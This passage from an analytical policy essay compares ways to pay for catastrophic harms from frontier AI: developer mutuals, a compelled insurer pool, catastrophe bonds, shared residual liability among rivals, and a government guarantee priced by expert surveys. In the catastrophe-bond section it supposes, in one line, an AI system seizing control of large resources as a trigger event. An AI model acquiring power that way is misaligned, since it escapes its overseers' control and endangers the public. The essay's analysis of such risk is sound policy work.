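A mutual would also require rival developers to trust one another. To set fair premiums, it would need to know about unreleased models and weak safeguards, the secrets a competitor would most like to learn. Reactor owners had less to hide from one another when they built their own institutions, because they mostly served different regions. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses the example of large American law firms, many of which have formed mutuals to insure against malpractice even though they compete. But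 a law firm's mutual does not decide whether a rival may open for business. If the law required cover that only one mutual sold, its founding members could keep out a newcomer by refusing it membership or overcharging it. To prevent this, a legislature would have to give newcomers a right to join on fair terms.

### Compelling insurers to form a pool

The threat in Trout's proposal is a joint underwriting association that the government would force insurers to form and fund. If 25 insurers each took $80m of every policy, the pool could give each developer $2bn of cover. Each insurer would owe $400m if all five developers had losses that used up their full cover in the same year. Trout expects higher premiums and somewhat less spending on prevention than with a mutual, but still considers the pool an excellent second choice.

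Trout cites American Nuclear Insurers as a precedent for forcing insurers to take part. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because American insurers formed their nuclear pool before the Price-Anderson Act and chose how much cover to offer. Requiring a pool to supply $2bn of cover for a risk its members don't want is more intrusive, and insurers might leave a state that imposed it. If they stayed, regulators would need to limit the price, since unwilling insurers could comply by quoting a premium that nobody would pay.

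Either institution would probably have a monopoly. One advantage is that an insurer without competitors keeps the benefit of any safety research it funds. But Trout points out a danger if victims have to prove negligence. Courts often judge a company's care by what is normal in its industry, so a monopoly insurer would owe less if normal practice stayed lax. It would want the worst developer to reach the usual standard but might resist raising that standard. Under strict liability, it would pay for accidents regardless of the standard, so it would gain from preventing them. The insurance mandate therefore works better with the strict liability from his 2024 paper than with existing negligence law.

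Neither a mutual nor a pool could open on the day a mandate became law. A legislature could avoid an accidental ban by making the requirement take effect only after one of them was ready to sell the full amount of coverage. That would weaken the threat, because developers that disliked the mandate could postpone it by failing to agree. The government could keep both the threat and the safeguard against a ban if it had the power to impose the pool after a fixed date.

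### Catastrophe bonds for AI

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising the money from investors through catastrophe bonds instead. A developer would set up a separate company to issue the bond and hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly sum, called a coupon, and they would lose some or all of their money if a defined AI catastrophe happened.

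The bond has to define the event that triggers payment. The proposal describes three possibilities:

- A court orders the developer to pay damages. This is accurate but could take years.
- Something measurable happens, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources. This is quick, but the measurement may not match the harm.
- Losses from AI across the whole industry pass a threshold. Nobody has to prove which company was responsible, so a careless developer may escape part of the consequences.

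A bond could combine two of them. For example, the money could go into escrow (an account that neither side controls) when a technical failure occurs, and be released when a court confirms liability.

The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year. To this it adds four to six times that amount because the risk is new and hard to model, which gives a coupon of 10–14%. An investor with $1m in the bond would receive $100,000 to $140,000 a year and could lose the whole $1m. If five developers each paid $10m a year, their combined $50m would pay for about $350m to $500m of cover. The five would share that cover, which is at most a quarter of Trout's $2bn. At the same rates, a developer that wanted $2bn for itself would pay $200m to $280m a year.

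Investors usually like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes and earthquakes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster would probably cause technology shares to fall, so investors would lose money on the bond when their other investments were also doing badly. They could protect themselves by betting against those shares, but this adds to the cost.

AI Frontiers hopes that the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years, and that an independent safety index, which does not yet exist, would make riskier developers pay more. The proposal treats a failure to sell the bonds as useful information, because it could mean that AI is more dangerous than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors had no way to judge the danger. Trout and colleagues make the related criticism that developers know far more about their models than investors do,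 so somebody would still have to assess the models before anyone could price a bond sensibly.

Bonds could therefore add to the cover that a mutual or pool provides, but they are an unsafe basis for a mandate. The proposal suggests that regulators might require a minimum amount of bond cover before licensing a developer. Under that rule, a developer could lose its licence because of a temporary drop in investor confidence.

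### Making rivals pay the excess

Friedman would let developers decide whether to insure. Under his plan for shared residual liability, if one frontier company caused more damage than it could pay for, all the others would have to pay the rest, with each company's share based on how risky it was. He takes the idea from the funds through which American insurers pay the customers of a failed competitor.

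Suppose a disaster costs $300bn and the company responsible can pay $100bn. Its four rivals owe the other $200bn. A formula assigns them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the industry's remaining risk, so they owe $80bn, $60bn, $40bn and $20bn. If the company that owes $20bn has only $5bn, it goes bankrupt over an accident it did not cause, and someone has to cover the missing $15bn or the victims won't receive it.

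Friedman expects this exposure to make companies watch each other, share safety tools and agree on common precautions. He suggests an exemption from competition law so that they can do this without legal risk. He also answers the objection that a company will be less careful if its rivals pay for part of its mistakes. The rivals would pay only after the company had spent everything it had, so its owners would already have lost their investment. A legislature could instead make the rivals pay earlier to keep a valuable company in business, and require that company to repay them over time.

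The formula for each developer's share is a weaker part of the plan. Friedman suggests basing it on computing power, model size and AI revenue, which measure the scale of a company's work better than the care it takes. A developer that doubled its safety spending would owe the same share, although it would still gain if its safety work made a disaster anywhere in the industry less likely.

This plan does not require anyone to buy insurance in advance, so a shortage of insurance could not stop development. The danger is that investors would leave. An American reactor owner can owe at most about $166m per reactor for another owner's accident, but developers under Friedman's plan would have no such limit unless the legislature added one. Investors might refuse to back a careful start-up because they could not judge the safety of its four largest competitors. A limit on what each company could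 owe would reduce that fear, but it would also leave more of the largest losses unpaid.

### Who pays for the largest losses

Trout's two papers are in some tension. The 2024 argument for a liability cap assumes that insurance will add a lot to what a developer can pay, but the 2025 mandate would require perhaps $2bn of cover. If a developer with $50bn in assets and that much insurance caused a $1tn disaster, it could pay only about $52bn, well below a $200bn cap.

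| Part of the loss | Amount | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | $2bn | The mutual or pool |
| The developer's assets | $50bn | The developer's owners and lenders |
| The rest of the liability up to the cap | $148bn | Victims, unless rivals or the government pay |
| Losses above the cap | $800bn | Victims, unless the government pays |

The compulsory policy pays 0.2% of the damage. The cap makes no difference to this developer, which runs out of money long before reaching it. If the developer had $300bn, the cap would matter, because victims would receive about $100bn less than the company could have paid. Shared residual liability could cover the amount in the third row of the table, but not the amount in the fourth if the cap applied to the whole industry.

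In a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposed making developers buy a government guarantee for losses that no private insurer could cover. They would pay a fee for each large training run. A government agency would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and regularly surveyed experts, including the developers, would estimate its likelihood. If the experts put the chance at one in 10,000 and the agency put the cost at $1tn, the fee would be $100m.

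Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout would rely on a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays respondents more when their answer is more common than the group predicted. If the experts expected 10% of their colleagues to choose an estimate and 20% did, those who chose it would earn a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly as long as they think most others will too. The government could also ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

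Trout prefers this to Weil's punitive damages, which he expects would vary from jury to jury and give developers little information about what to fix. A developer could see from the survey which danger was raising its fee. Trout would spend the money on safety research, with larger public contributions for projects that many developers supported. If a disaster killed everyone, the guarantee would be worthless and the fee would only be a tax on risk.

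A government guarantee stops the seller from leaving the market, which is one way compulsory cover can become a ban, but the price could still be unaffordable. If the experts put the chance at 1% instead of one in 10,000, the fee for a single training run would rise from $100m to $10bn. Few developers could pay that, and whether they should stop would depend on a survey about an event nobody has observed.
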